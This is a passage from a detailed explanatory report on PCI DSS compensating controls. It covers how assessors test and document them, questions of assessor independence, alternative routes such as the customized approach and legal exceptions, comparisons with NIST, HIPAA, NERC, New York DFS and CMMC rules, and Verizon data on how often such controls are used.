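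The assessor at SecureTrust found the constraints field the most interesting to read. One client had fallen behind and forgotten to rescan its systems, which the assessor considered plain non-compliance. Another wrote that following the requirement would cost $2 million it did not have in its budget, and the assessor called this a valid reason. An assessor who shared Verizon's view that expense alone is not enough would have asked whether the client was truly unable to pay. The mail-order company has a stronger case, because it can point to a field length and a closed supplier. The assessor might still ask whether it examined the mainframe before buying the rival, and what it planned to do about the passwords.

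**Definition of compensating controls.** Here the company explains how the substitute meets the requirement's aims and deals with any added risk. SecureTrust's assessor recommended writing for a reader who has never worked in information security, because many people read the worksheet after the assessor has finished. A company that monitors its password file, for example, should describe what triggers the alarm, who receives it and what that person does next, rather than writing only "We monitor the password file."

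**Objective.** The company writes down both objectives so that a reader can compare them. In the example, the original objective is to stop an attacker from discovering a password, and the new one is to stop the attacker from using it. The assessor has to decide whether that change is acceptable. It probably is for the mainframe, but the compensating control doesn't protect an employee who also uses "order1" on another system.

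The **identified risk** is the additional risk from not having the original control. SecureTrust's assessor used the guidance column in PCI DSS as a starting point. According to the guidance for Requirement 8.3.6, attackers often look first for accounts with weak passwords. The risk that staff reuse passwords is specific to the company, as is a possible remedy, issuing random mainframe passwords that nobody uses anywhere else.

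For maintenance, SecureTrust's assessor wanted to know whether the support teams were aware of the compensating control and whether anyone checked planned changes that might remove it. A technician who did not know why the mainframe refused direct connections could easily mistake the refusal for a fault and allow them again.

### How the assessor tests the gateway

For most requirements, PCI SSC provides the test. For Requirement 8.3.6, the assessor examines the system's password settings, which in this case would only confirm that the mainframe fails. PCI DSS has no testing procedure for a gateway that the company designed itself, so the assessor has to devise one:

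- An employee tries to reach the mainframe's login screen from an office computer without using the gateway.
- An employee enters the right password at the gateway but has no token.
- An employee logs in properly and then tries to open a session under a colleague's mainframe ID.
- An operator copies the password file, and the assessor watches whether the alarm reaches someone and what they do.
- The assessor examines the network rules for any other device that can connect to the mainframe.

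Suppose the last test reveals a connection that the rival's maintenance contractor used and nobody removed. The gateway works as the worksheet describes, but anyone on that connection can bypass it. The company has to close the connection, and the assessor has to test again before marking the requirement "In Place".

The assessor also has to establish when the control began. SecureTrust gives the example of a business that stops installing critical updates during the holiday season and strengthens its logging, access controls and intrusion protection instead. The business must have those measures running and documented when the updates stop. (A strict assessor might ask whether a self-imposed freeze is really a constraint.) To check the extra logging, SecureTrust's assessor would look for current log entries and for entries from months earlier, when the original control stopped being workable.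 The mail-order company therefore needs gateway logs going back to January 2026, when it took over the mainframe. If the logs begin in October, the mainframe had weak passwords and no compensating control from January until then.

### What goes into the report

The assessor keeps the evidence in workpapers, which include test results, screenshots, configuration data and interview notes, and summarizes them in the Report on Compliance. In its report template, PCI SSC directs assessors to identify the evidence for each finding by reference number, avoid generic wording, and have someone in their firm review the report for quality before it is issued.

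The compensating control worksheet has one field on testing, for explaining how the control was "validated and tested". The template requires much more detail for the customized approach. The assessor must list each test separately, with the items tested, the evidence examined and how the results show that the control meets its objective. The assessor must also document tests of whether the organization maintains the control. An assessor could give the same detail for the gateway, but a much shorter entry would fill the field. A later reader might then need the workpapers to learn exactly how the assessor had tried to bypass the gateway.

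The company then submits the report, including the worksheet, to its acquirer or the card brand. It does not need approval for the gateway from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which cannot approve particular compensating controls because it is not on site and cannot review the whole environment (PCI SSC, 2012). The council trains assessors in the intent of the requirements and leaves the decision to them.

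### A new assessment each year

A favorable finding in November 2026 does not carry over to 2027. PCI SSC requires the organization to document each compensating control every year and the assessor to evaluate it thoroughly in each annual assessment. Under the PCI SSC template, assessors may not copy responses from earlier assessments. Even if the gateway has not changed, the company could have hired a contractor who needs access from outside, or a supplier might have found a way to lengthen the password field. The assessor also has to consider whether faster hardware or a newly discovered flaw in the gateway has made an attack easier.

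PCI DSS does not limit how many times an organization can renew a compensating control. According to SecureTrust, some people in the industry expect an organization to use a compensating control in the first year, budget for a permanent solution in the second, and follow the original requirement in the third. SecureTrust's assessor found that not all companies followed this schedule, mostly because of budgets. The assessor considered renewal acceptable as long as the control was still necessary and viable. If the move to a new system is delayed from 2028 to 2030, the company can submit the gateway again, but its explanation of the constraint will be less convincing each time.

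### Can the assessor be independent?

The company being assessed hires and pays the assessor, and can choose another firm next year. An assessor who rejects the gateway creates an expensive problem for the client. Rejecting it may still serve the client better, since a breach would cost more, but the client may disagree. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* lists eight principles for assessors, and the first is to uphold the best interest of the client. Others call for consistent procedures and an appropriate interpretation of the standards. The document could have put cardholders first, since their data is at risk.

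According to SecureTrust, an Internal Security Assessor, who is an employee trained by PCI SSC, can validate the control instead of an outside firm. That employee then judges a control that colleagues designed and that the employer wants to pass.

In announcing the June 2026 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council said that the organization being assessed is responsible for developing, implementing and maintaining the control, and that an assessor who was involved in designing or implementing it cannot also assess it. PCI DSS already stated this restriction on assessors for the customized approach, but Appendix B does not state it for compensating controls. The guidance applies it to both.

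The line between advice and design is not obvious. An assessor who tells the mail-order company that lockout cannot count is explaining the standard. If the assessor suggests a gateway with a second token and draws the network diagram, the assessor has designed the control. An assessor who reads a draft and remarks that an employee could still log in under a colleague's name is somewhere between the two. SecureTrust's practice of writing the worksheet with the client was compatible with the rule if the assessor only helped to describe an existing control, but drafting it jointly can easily change the control too.

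*PCI DSS*, an article by Forvis Mazars, a consulting firm that employs ten assessors, advises organizations to separate advisory and assessment roles early. It recommends confirming that "the individual or team" doing the assessment did not help to build the control. Under this advice, one team at a firm could design the gateway and another could assess it. That prevents people from assessing their own work, but the firm would still lose money and some reputation if its assessors rejected what its advisers had sold. The PCI SSC report template has a section on additional services provided by the assessor's firm, so an acquirer can at least look there for such an arrangement.

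PCI SSC also supervises the firms. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) requires a firm to meet independence requirements, have a conflict-of-interest policy, run its own quality assurance, retain its workpapers and complete an annual quality questionnaire. The council can audit a firm, put it through a remediation process and, as a last step, revoke its qualification. It also has narrower penalties, such as excluding a firm for at least a year from its program for associate assessors, who work under a mentor, without removing the firm's main qualification (PCI Security Standards Council, *Can PCI SSC revoke a QSA Company's eligibility to participate*).

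These reviews are probably better at catching careless work than lenient judgement. An auditor can see that a worksheet has an empty field, that the assessor copied last year's text, or that the workpapers contain no test of the gateway. If the assessor tested everything and concluded that the gateway offsets a six-character password, the auditor would have to show that the conclusion was unreasonable, which is difficult when the standard has no numerical threshold.

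### When two assessors disagree

One assessor might accept the mail-order company's gateway because a cracked password no longer gives access to anyone else's account. Another might reject it because the company has replaced the original objective with an easier one. Both could use Appendix B to defend their decisions. If the company changes assessment firms between 2026 and 2027, the same control might pass in the first year and fail in the second.

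Past decisions could help settle such disagreements, but Verizon found no public collection of them in 2015, and there still does not seem to be one. Assessment firms occasionally publish examples. ControlCase's *Compensating Controls* (2015), a set of conference slides, gives as an acceptable case an old payment system that could not encrypt the card numbers in its database.

Confidentiality is probably one reason nobody has built a fuller collection. PCI SSC requires assessment firms to keep what they learn from clients confidential unless a legal authority compels disclosure. Organizations also have good reason to keep their reports private, since an attacker could learn from the mail-order company's worksheet exactly which machine has six-character passwords and what protects it. The council could publish anonymous summaries, including those of rejected cases, without revealing much that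 an attacker could use.

The acquirer can still refuse a control that the assessor accepted. SecureTrust wrote that the assessor is responsible for accepting or rejecting a compensating control, but warned that later readers may reject a worksheet with too little detail and send it back for more work. In June 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council advised organizations planning to use a compensating control to work out with their acquirer or card brand what they must validate and report. The mail-order company would be wise to do this before it buys the gateway. The acquirer has more reason to be strict than the assessor, because it does not depend on the company for assessment fees and may face penalties from the card brands if a merchant fails to comply. But it also earns money from the merchant's card payments, and it normally judges the gateway from the documents without testing it.

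## What other routes do PCI DSS and other standards offer when a requirement is not met?

Instead of building a gateway, the mail-order company with six-character mainframe passwords could keep the passwords and promise to retire the mainframe by March 2028. Or a senior manager could sign a memo stating that the company understands and accepts the risk.

Building the gateway is substitution, because the company replaces the required safeguard with another one. The promise is postponement, because the company still intends to meet the requirement but has less protection until it does. The memo is risk acceptance, in which someone with authority decides that the danger is tolerable and nothing else changes. Real arrangements often mix these. For example, the gateway leaves some residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place), which the company has to accept until the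 mainframe is gone.

An assessor can accept a substitute control under PCI DSS, but a plan or memo alone results in a finding of "Not in Place". Standards in other industries have different rules about which of these are acceptable.

### The customized approach

The customized approach is also a form of substitution, but the company needs no constraint to use it. Organizations had told the PCI Security Standards Council that they wanted to use newer technologies that did not fit the wording of its requirements. In return for this freedom, PCI SSC expects more work. For each customized control, the company must:

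- describe the control in a document called a controls matrix
- perform a targeted risk analysis
- test the control and record the methods and results
- monitor the control and keep evidence that it is effective.

A targeted risk analysis compares the company's own control with the original requirement. The company identifies the harmful event that the requirement is meant to prevent, then explains how its control changes the likelihood and impact of that event. Under Requirement 12.3.2, the company must repeat the analysis at least once every 12 months and have senior management approve the documents. The worksheet for a compensating control has a field for the added risk but no line for a senior manager's approval.

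The assessment firm usd describes a client that chose the customized approach for Requirement 3.4.2, which restricts the copying of card numbers by people working remotely. The firm observed that this approach gives companies flexibility but also more responsibility, because they have to keep their own designs compliant.

The PCI Security Standards Council intends the customized approach for "risk-mature" organizations, with staff trained in complex risk analysis and executives who consider risk across the whole business. Lauren Holloway told the council's blog that the approach is not a way to avoid requirements, and is not meant for a company that discovers during an assessment that it has failed one. Switching at that point would probably delay the assessment significantly while the company designed and documented its control. Holloway also thought a company that needs an assessor's help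 with the design might be a poor candidate, since it could have trouble maintaining the control afterwards.

Merchants that fill in a self-assessment questionnaire cannot use the customized approach, although they may have an assessor carry out a full assessment instead. Several requirements have no stated objective, so no company can customize them.

The mail-order company's mainframe would fail the customized approach, because a thief with its password file can still check guesses offline, contrary to the stated objective. The compensating control worksheet lets the company state a different objective, but the customized approach does not, so a company with an identical gateway and better documentation would get a worse result under the customized approach. The mail-order company could still use the customized approach to meet the same requirement on its newer systems, since PCI SSC confirmed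 in June 2026 that a company can use both options if it documents each separately.

### Legal exceptions and "Not in Place"

The acquiring bank can ask a merchant to complete the action plan on PCI SSC's self-assessment form for requirements that are "Not in Place". Under PCI DSS, the bank can supervise the postponed repair, but the merchant remains non-compliant until it is done.

Only PCI SSC can postpone a requirement without that consequence. When it adds a requirement, it can designate the requirement a best practice until a future date, and under its report template, assessors mark the requirement "Not Applicable" until then. Everyone gets the extra time, whether or not they have a constraint.

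A legal exception leaves the requirement "Not in Place" without making the company non-compliant. Suppose a company operates in two countries and one of them bans a type of encryption that PCI DSS requires. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's definition, the company may claim the exception only where that law applies, so it must still encrypt card data in the other country. The assessor has to confirm that the law exists and describe it in the report. The acquirer or card brand must then do an additional review, according to the Council's *Can the "Compliant but with Legal exception" option in the AOC*.

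That FAQ answer also covers laws that obstruct the assessor. If a government lockdown keeps the assessor out of a data center, the affected requirements are "Not Tested" and the company is "Non-Compliant". A company with a working safeguard might therefore fail because nobody could inspect it, even though a company that the law prevents from having the safeguard gets a qualified pass. This is probably because an assessor can check a law remotely but has to see a safeguard in the data center to confirm that it is in place.

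The legal exception depends only on the law, however strong or weak any substitute is. It is the closest thing in PCI DSS to formal risk acceptance, although the company does not choose the risk and the acquirer must review it.

### "In Place with Remediation" and its successor

None of these routes suits the online shop that forgot its July scan and has since fixed its process. In *PCI DSS 4.0*, an undated article for the security firm GuidePoint, Mengel wrote that under earlier versions of PCI DSS such a shop technically could not be fully compliant until it had completed a year of on-time scans.

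In March 2022, PCI DSS version 4.0 added the finding "In Place with Remediation". A merchant could select this finding on PCI SSC's self-assessment form if a requirement was not met when first tested but the merchant fixed the problem before completing the self-assessment. The merchant also had to identify why the control had failed, set up processes to prevent a recurrence and explain all of this in an appendix. The merchant would then pass, but the form would show that the requirement had needed remediation.

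Members of the council's Board of Advisors and its roundtable of assessment firms worried that the mark could "falsely give the impression of different qualities of compliance", according to usd's *PCI DSS 4.0* (2022). A customer choosing between two suppliers might prefer the one without it, although both had passed. But the impression may not have been false, since a customer might reasonably want to know that one supplier had scanned its systems all year and the other had not.

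The council withdrew the finding in December 2022, after nine months. In *Changes to PCI DSS v4.0 Reporting*, Goodspeed (2022) reported that stakeholders had found it valuable but thought there might be a better way to encourage continuous security. The council planned to replace it with a separate worksheet in early 2023.

The PCI Security Standards Council published the Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) worksheet on 28 June 2023. The council's *New PCI DSS v4.x Worksheet and Guidelines Published to Support Security* (2023) made it mandatory for every version 4.0 assessment in which an outside assessor produced a full report. It was optional for internal assessors and merchants assessing themselves. The worksheet recorded each problem, its cause, and the steps the company had taken to correct it and prevent a recurrence. Schellman, another assessment firm, recommended using it to track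 every repair, not only missed periodic tasks.

The worksheet was internal to the assessor and the company, unlike the finding it replaced. Mengel explained that acquirers and card brands did not receive it by default and had no contractual right to it under the PCI framework. He acknowledged that some organizations might see it as a written record of their failings, and advised asking a lawyer whether an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain it.

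The PCI Security Standards Council discontinued the worksheet on 20 March 2024, with immediate effect, after less than nine months (*Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) Worksheet Discontinued*, 2024). The council said on its blog that the worksheet had created business challenges that outweighed its benefits, and that misunderstandings had led people to use it in unintended ways. It did not describe the challenges or the misuse. One challenge may have been the fear of leaving evidence for a lawsuit. Some companies may also have treated the worksheet as an excuse for poor planning, which O'Connor and Bloomfield had explicitly ruled out in their training slides.

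Assessors now decide whether a company has repaired a lapse well enough, and record their reasons in their workpapers and the full report. The attestation that customers receive has no box for a repaired lapse, but still has one for a compensating control. It therefore shows when a company admitted it could not lengthen its passwords and used a compensating control, but not when a shop forgot a scan and later repaired the lapse.

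### NIST: compensating controls for government systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalog of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53. A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, sorts many of them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of these controls, and other organizations may use them voluntarily.

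PCI DSS is a minimum, but a NIST baseline is a starting point that an agency adjusts, which is called tailoring. If a control doesn't apply, the agency can remove it without replacing it. For example, a system with no wireless network needs no wireless security. An agency uses a compensating control when it still needs the protection but cannot sensibly implement the control that normally provides it.

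NIST gives three common reasons for using a compensating control: the baseline control is technically infeasible, it is not cost effective, or it would interfere with the organization's work. Allowing cost as a reason is much more lenient than PCI DSS, whose Appendix B does not mention cost. An agency that can afford the baseline control can still cite this reason if the control would cost more than it is worth.

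The agency must first look for a substitute in the NIST catalog and may use other sources only if the catalog has nothing suitable. It must explain how the substitute satisfies the security requirement and why the agency could not implement the original control. The substitute should provide "equivalent or comparable protection", which is about as open to dispute as the "similar level of defense" in PCI DSS.

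One of NIST's examples is an office of three people, where it is difficult to apply separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. The office might instead use more frequent auditing, targeted training or stronger screening of staff. Another example is a control room where a locked screen could delay an urgent response. Extra physical security might replace the automatic screen lock there.

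NIST's conditions have no counterpart to the PCI DSS rule that a substitute must go "above and beyond" other requirements, so an agency could try to cite a control already in its baseline. The need for comparable protection should rule out most such attempts, since a safeguard already in place adds nothing to replace the missing one, but the agency's officials would have to notice this themselves.

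The agency records its reasons in the system's security plan, and responsible officials approve them along with the plan. Those officials also have to accept the remaining risk, and NIST describes the final decision to authorize a system as a decision to accept risk. Unlike a PCI DSS assessor, who gives an opinion on a control but can't accept risk for the company, an agency official can accept risk and is responsible for doing so. But the official may also be eager to get the system running soon.

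When tailoring, agencies may not remove controls that a law, regulation or policy requires, and the White House budget office can prohibit them from tailoring particular controls. NIST writes that compensating controls used for technological reasons "may be temporary and used only until the system is updated", but it sets no deadline for the update.

### HIPAA: "addressable" safeguards for health records

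US hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them must follow the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule dates from 2003 and divides its detailed instructions, called implementation specifications, into "required" and "addressable". Encrypting stored health records is addressable.

A clinic must first assess whether an "addressable" safeguard is reasonable and appropriate for its circumstances, and may consider its size, its technical capabilities and the cost. If the safeguard is reasonable and appropriate, the clinic must implement it. If not, *§ 164.306 Security standards*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the clinic to document why and to implement an "equivalent alternative measure if reasonable and appropriate".

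The final condition can allow an organization to go without a substitute. Suppose the clinic has an old ultrasound machine that cannot encrypt its images. It could use another safeguard instead, by keeping the machine in a locked room and disconnecting it from the network. But if it concludes that no alternative is reasonable either, it can write down its reasons and neither encrypt the images nor use an alternative. The clinic must still meet the broader standard to which the specification belongs, but it has accepted the risk of going without that particular safeguard. Under PCI DSS, an assessor could not excuse a missing compensating control on the grounds that a substitute would have been unreasonable.

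Nobody outside the clinic has to approve its decision. The clinic must keep the documentation for six years and, under the eCFR text, review its security measures as needed to keep protection reasonable and appropriate. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, but often has no reason to read a clinic's reasoning until after a complaint or a breach, when it is easier to recognize a bad decision, such as leaving a laptop unencrypted.

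In January 2025, HHS proposed to make nearly all of these specifications mandatory. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* explains that the proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable specifications. Bourque's *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (2026) says HHS was responding to a substantial increase between 2018 and 2023 in data breaches affecting 500 or more people.

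The proposal would still allow substitutes. It lists specific exceptions to the encryption requirement, including one for equipment that does not support encryption. An organization using that exception would need a written plan to move the data to equipment that does, and would have to protect the data with compensating controls in the meantime. The clinic could therefore keep its ultrasound machine for a while, but could no longer decide for itself that encryption was unreasonable. The exception allows both a substitute and a delay, much as PCI SSC does for unsupported operating systems.

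The old rule is still in force. HHS had aimed to publish a final version in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that HHS has moved the project from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm suspects that HHS will finalize only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. HHS could drop the change to addressable specifications.

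The EHR Association, a trade group for companies that make electronic health record software, wrote in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that the delay gives HHS time to get the rule right but also has drawbacks. One of its concerns is that the proposal refers to outside authorities without naming them. Encryption would have to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards", a phrase that the association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) criticizes as undefined. A mandatory safeguard with an undefined standard would still require judgement, because the clinic would have to argue about whether its encryption was good enough instead of whether it needed encryption.

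### NERC: asking permission in the electricity industry

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for utilities and other companies that run the high-voltage grid. A few CIP requirements apply only "where technically feasible". A company that cannot meet one of these may request a technical feasibility exception under Appendix 4D of NERC's Rules of Procedure.

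For example, CIP-007 requires utilities to limit failed login attempts on certain equipment, or to generate an alert after too many, where technically feasible. An old device in a substation might be unable to do either. The utility would ask its regional entity, which monitors compliance in its part of the grid, for an exception and describe how it will protect the device instead.

Besides technical impossibility, a utility can justify an exception by arguing that strict compliance would endanger people, conflict with another law or do more harm than good to the reliability of the grid. It can also argue that it cannot get parts in time or must wait for a planned outage. In those cases, the exception postpones compliance. Cost is also an accepted ground, but only if it far exceeds the benefit to reliability, which is a stricter test than NIST's.

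A utility with an exception must still comply with the requirement, but it may do so through other measures that achieve at least a comparable level of security. The regional entity can approve an exception with an expiry date, or without one for equipment that will probably never be able to comply.

This option is distinctive because an outside body has to agree to it. The mail-order company can run its gateway for ten months before an assessor sees it, then learn that it is not good enough. A utility, by contrast, gets its answer from the body that would otherwise penalize it. Reaching agreement takes time on both sides, which may be why the option exists for only some of the requirements.

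NERC avoids other exceptions by writing the limits of old equipment into the requirement itself. Under CIP-007, a password must have at least eight characters, or as many as the device supports if that is fewer. If a utility owned the mail-order company's mainframe, its six-character passwords would satisfy this rule without an exception, worksheet or gateway. PCI DSS also allows shorter passwords on systems that cannot support 12 characters, but requires at least eight. NERC's version saves a lot of paperwork, but the rule gives the utility no reason to compensate for the short passwords.

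### New York: approval by the security chief

The New York State Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, gives the decision to the company's own chief information security officer (CISO).

Since November 2025, covered companies have generally had to use multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses their information systems. The CISO may instead approve "reasonably equivalent or more secure" compensating controls in writing, and the company must review them at least annually. Section 500.12 does not require a constraint that prevents the company from using multi-factor authentication, so a bank that could install it may still use an alternative that its CISO considers equivalent. Although the rule uses the term "compensating controls", this option is closer to the customized approach in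 PCI DSS.

The encryption rule in section 500.15 is almost the reverse. It does require a constraint, since a company may use an alternative for stored data only if encryption is infeasible. But the alternative only has to be "effective", and the rule doesn't require it to be equivalent to encryption. The CISO must approve the alternative in writing and review at least once a year whether encryption is feasible and whether the alternative is effective. A 2023 amendment removed a similar option for data crossing external networks, presumably because the department no longer believed that companies had a good reason not to encrypt it.

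A CISO has little independence from the company, and may face more pressure to approve a substitute than an outside assessor does. The written approval at least records who made the decision. The CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive also sign an annual filing to the department that either certifies material compliance or acknowledges the failures, with a timeline for fixing any that remain. The filing does not have to list approved substitutes, but the department can demand the supporting records. It has brought enforcement cases against companies that had neither multi-factor authentication nor an approved alternative.

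### CMMC: 180 days to finish

The US Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check how contractors protect sensitive information. Contractors at Level 2, who handle sensitive but unclassified information, must meet 110 requirements. A contractor starts with a score of 110 and loses points for each requirement it has not met. Nearly all requirements are worth one, three or five points.

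A contractor that does not meet every requirement may receive a conditional status and finish the work under a plan of action and milestones. It needs a score of at least 88 and may postpone only one-point requirements, with a narrow exception for encryption. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, cannot be postponed either. The requirement to have a system security plan has no point value, but an assessor cannot complete the assessment without the plan. The conditional status expires unless the contractor completes everything on the plan of action and passes a further assessment of those items within 180 days.

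Under these rules, the importance of a missed requirement matters more than the total score. A contractor that misses 20 one-point requirements, all of which it may postpone, scores 90 and can receive conditional status. A competitor that meets every requirement except multi-factor authentication, which it lacks entirely, loses five points and scores 105. It cannot receive conditional status, because it may not postpone a five-point requirement. PCI DSS does not rank requirements this way in its findings, and any unmet requirement makes a merchant non-compliant.

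CMMC allows an "enduring exception" for a system on which full compliance is not feasible, such as test equipment or a replica of a system that the military already uses. The contractor describes the circumstances and any mitigations in its security plan, and the assessor scores the requirement as met. CMMC sets no end date for the exception and does not expressly require the mitigations to be equivalent to the original requirement. If the mitigations are strong, the contractor has substituted one safeguard for another, but if they are weak, it comes close to accepting a risk to information that belongs to the government.

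The program also recognizes a "temporary deficiency", which is a fixable problem that arises after a contractor has implemented a requirement. An example is encryption software whose latest security update the government has not yet validated. The assessor can score the requirement as met if the contractor has a plan to fix the problem and is making progress. There is no standard time limit. The department's chief information officer can also rule that a contractor's alternative to a requirement is equally effective, which is the program's clearest form of substitution.

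The mail-order company's mainframe would be hard to fit under these rules. If the company received conditional status on 10 November 2026, the 180 days would end on 9 May 2027, ten months before the mainframe's planned retirement in March 2028. The company might claim an enduring exception, but it would be hard to argue that compliance is impossible for a machine with a retirement date.

### The rules side by side

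The table compares the routes still available. The last column gives the main consequence for an organization that neither meets the requirement nor qualifies for the alternative. For PCI DSS, McDermott's *ICYMI* lists fines and higher interchange fees, which merchants pay on card transactions, among the possible costs.

| Route | Who approves it | Must protection be equivalent? | Time limit | Who is told | Penalty |
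|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS compensating control | The assessor; the acquirer may refuse it | "Similar level of defense" | None; new assessment each year | The acquirer or card brand; customers may see a tick | Fines or higher fees, through contracts |
| PCI DSS customized approach | Senior management, then the assessor | Must meet the objective and match or exceed the original security | None; new risk analysis each year | The acquirer or card brand; customers may see a tick | As above |
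| PCI DSS legal exception | The assessor confirms the law; the acquirer or card brand reviews the claim | No | While the law prevents compliance | The acquirer or card brand; customers may see the rating | As above |
| NIST compensating control | Responsible officials in the organization | "Equivalent or comparable" | None fixed; may last until a system update | Officials who authorize the system | An official can refuse to let the system operate |
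| HIPAA addressable specification | The organization itself | Yes, if an equivalent alternative is reasonable | None; review as needed | Nobody routinely; HHS can ask | Civil fines |
| NERC technical feasibility exception | The regional entity | At least comparable | An expiry date, or none where justified | The regional entity and NERC | Fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
| New York, multi-factor authentication | The company's CISO, in writing | "Reasonably equivalent or more secure" | None; annual review | The department, if it asks | Civil fines |
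| New York, encryption of stored data | The company's CISO, in writing | Must be "effective" | None; annual review | The department, if it asks | Civil fines |
| CMMC plan of action | The rules fix what may wait; an assessment confirms completion | No | 180 days | The Department of Defense | Loss of status and of eligibility for contracts |
| CMMC enduring exception | Assessed with the security plan | No express test | None | The assessor, through the security plan | Loss of status and of eligibility for contracts |

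The strictest deadline applies to the CMMC plan of action, where a contractor may have nothing in place of the missing safeguard. Most substitutes can continue indefinitely if someone reviews them. That is sensible if the substitute is equivalent, since replacing it is not urgent. But if the reviewer was too generous, the organization may have weaker protection for years, and an annual review by the same person is unlikely to reveal the mistake. A deadline is much easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a contractor finished within 180 days without having to judge whether a substitute is comparable.

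How a standard words its equivalence test probably matters less than who interprets it. "Similar", "comparable" and "reasonably equivalent" are so close in meaning that the same gateway could satisfy all of them or none. But a regional entity has no stake in a utility's budget, an assessor depends on the client for fees, and a CISO works for the company that would pay for the original safeguard. HIPAA leaves the decision to the organization, without outside approval or routine disclosure. It is the only one of these regimes whose regulator has formally proposed to remove most of that discretion.

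## How often are compensating controls used, and for which requirements?

In Verizon's data, at least two-thirds of the companies that passed a PCI DSS assessment between 2012 and 2014 used a compensating control to do so. Since then, Verizon's yearly figure has ranged from 18% to 42%. But the later figures come from a different kind of report, so the actual drop in use may be smaller. In both periods, organizations used compensating controls for a small part of the standard, especially the rules on authentication and software updates.

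### Companies that passed, 2012–2014

For these years, Verizon studied final Reports on Compliance that its own assessors had written for organizations that passed, so the data exclude any organization that failed because its assessor refused a compensating control. The sample was probably about 97 organizations, the smallest number that could produce all the percentages Verizon gave for individual tests, such as 27.8%, 6.2% and 4.1%. At that size, each organization accounts for about one percentage point.

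The table shows how many companies used at least one compensating control under each requirement. A company that used five under Requirement 8 counts once.

| Requirement | Share of companies | What they had trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network security | 33% | Documenting insecure network services and how the company protected them |
| 2. Secure configurations | 41% | Unusual devices with few security settings; business partners that could not support newer protocols |
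| 3. Stored card data | 48% | Encryption that slowed systems down or was incompatible with them |
| 4. Card data in transit | 0% | |
| 5. Malicious software | 15% | Anti-virus software that interfered with other applications |
| 6. Secure systems and software | 30% | Installing updates on time, or at all on legacy systems |
| 7. Access by need to know | 0% | |
| 8. Authentication | 67% | Systems without secure login protocols; shared accounts |
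| 9. Physical access | 3% | Entry controls at companies with many sites |
| 10. Logging | 12% | Recording administrators' actions and failed logins; backing up logs |
| 11. Security testing | 14% | Detecting changed files and unauthorized wireless access points |
| 12. Policies | 3% | |

Adding up the percentages gives 266%, so the average company used compensating controls under two or three of the twelve requirements.

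Companies used compensating controls mostly for a few rules. The most common case was testing procedure 3.4.a, part of the rule that stored card numbers must be unreadable, for which 42% of companies needed a compensating control. No company used one for 76% of the controls and subcontrols in the standard, and at least one company did for each of the remaining 99.

Verizon found it hard to think of a good reason for a compensating control under Requirement 7, because most modern systems have access control built in and policies are easy to write. It also noted that the encryption needed for data in transit was well understood and that most organizations met that requirement easily.

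### The constraints that companies cited

Technical constraints were more common than business ones under most requirements. They accounted for 86% of compensating controls for malicious software, 74% for secure systems and 54% for stored data. Most compensating controls for physical access and security testing addressed business constraints. Verizon writes in the margin of its report that only 36% of compensating controls addressed a technical constraint, but this is incompatible with the breakdown by requirement and is probably a mistake.

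About a third of the technical constraints were limitations of an operating system or application. Another 21% came from a combination of infrastructure and application problems, and 12% from vendors that restricted changes to the systems they supported.

Among the business constraints, 36% were internal operational limitations and about the same share were financial or resource restrictions. Outside parties such as vendors accounted for 15%, and legal or contractual restrictions for 6%.

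The financial share seems to conflict with Verizon's view that cost alone is no justification. However, some of the companies may have been unable to pay, which Verizon thought might be legitimate, and the category also includes "resource" restrictions, which could mean a shortage of skilled staff rather than money. If business constraints were behind about a third of all compensating controls, as the breakdown by requirement suggests, financial and resource restrictions together were behind only roughly one in eight.

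Some of Verizon's examples are still hard to defend. Under Requirement 11, a few companies used a compensating control because they had no software to detect changes to critical files. Verizon said companies "don't typically budget for" this software, and that cheaper open-source tools exist but require technical expertise. A company that did not budget for a known requirement has planned badly, which is different from being unable to pay. Other companies lacked tools to scan for unauthorized wireless access points, and Verizon noted that many did not know they could walk around the building and look for them instead. In a small office, at least, that would have met the requirement without a compensating control.

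Verizon's own assessors had accepted all of these constraints. The published categories do not show how many of the companies with financial restrictions truly could not pay, so readers cannot tell whether the assessors applied Verizon's view.

### Draft reports, 2015–2023

Verizon later changed its method. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) and *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) use draft reports from interim assessments, which take place some months before the final assessment. The figures are the share of organizations with at least one compensating control anywhere in the standard, not the number of compensating controls.

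| Year | Organizations using at least one |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 37.5% |
| 2016 | 30.2% |
| 2017 | 41.8% |
| 2018 | 20.6% |
| 2019 | 24.7% |
| 2020 | 30.1% |
| 2021 | 22.2% |
| 2022 | 17.6% |
| 2023 | 25.4% |

The drop from 67% for authentication alone in 2012–2014 to these figures may reflect a change in Verizon's method. The later figures come from draft reports, which can miss compensating controls that appear in the final ones. For example, an assessor might visit a hotel in March and find an old server that cannot encrypt administrators' passwords. The draft report would record a failure. If the hotel built and documented a substitute by June, the final report would record a compensating control, which only Verizon's earlier method would have counted.

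Verizon reported that in 2023 only 14.3% of organizations had every required control in place at the interim assessment, so most still had something to fix before the final report. Some presumably used compensating controls to do this, but Verizon did not report how many.

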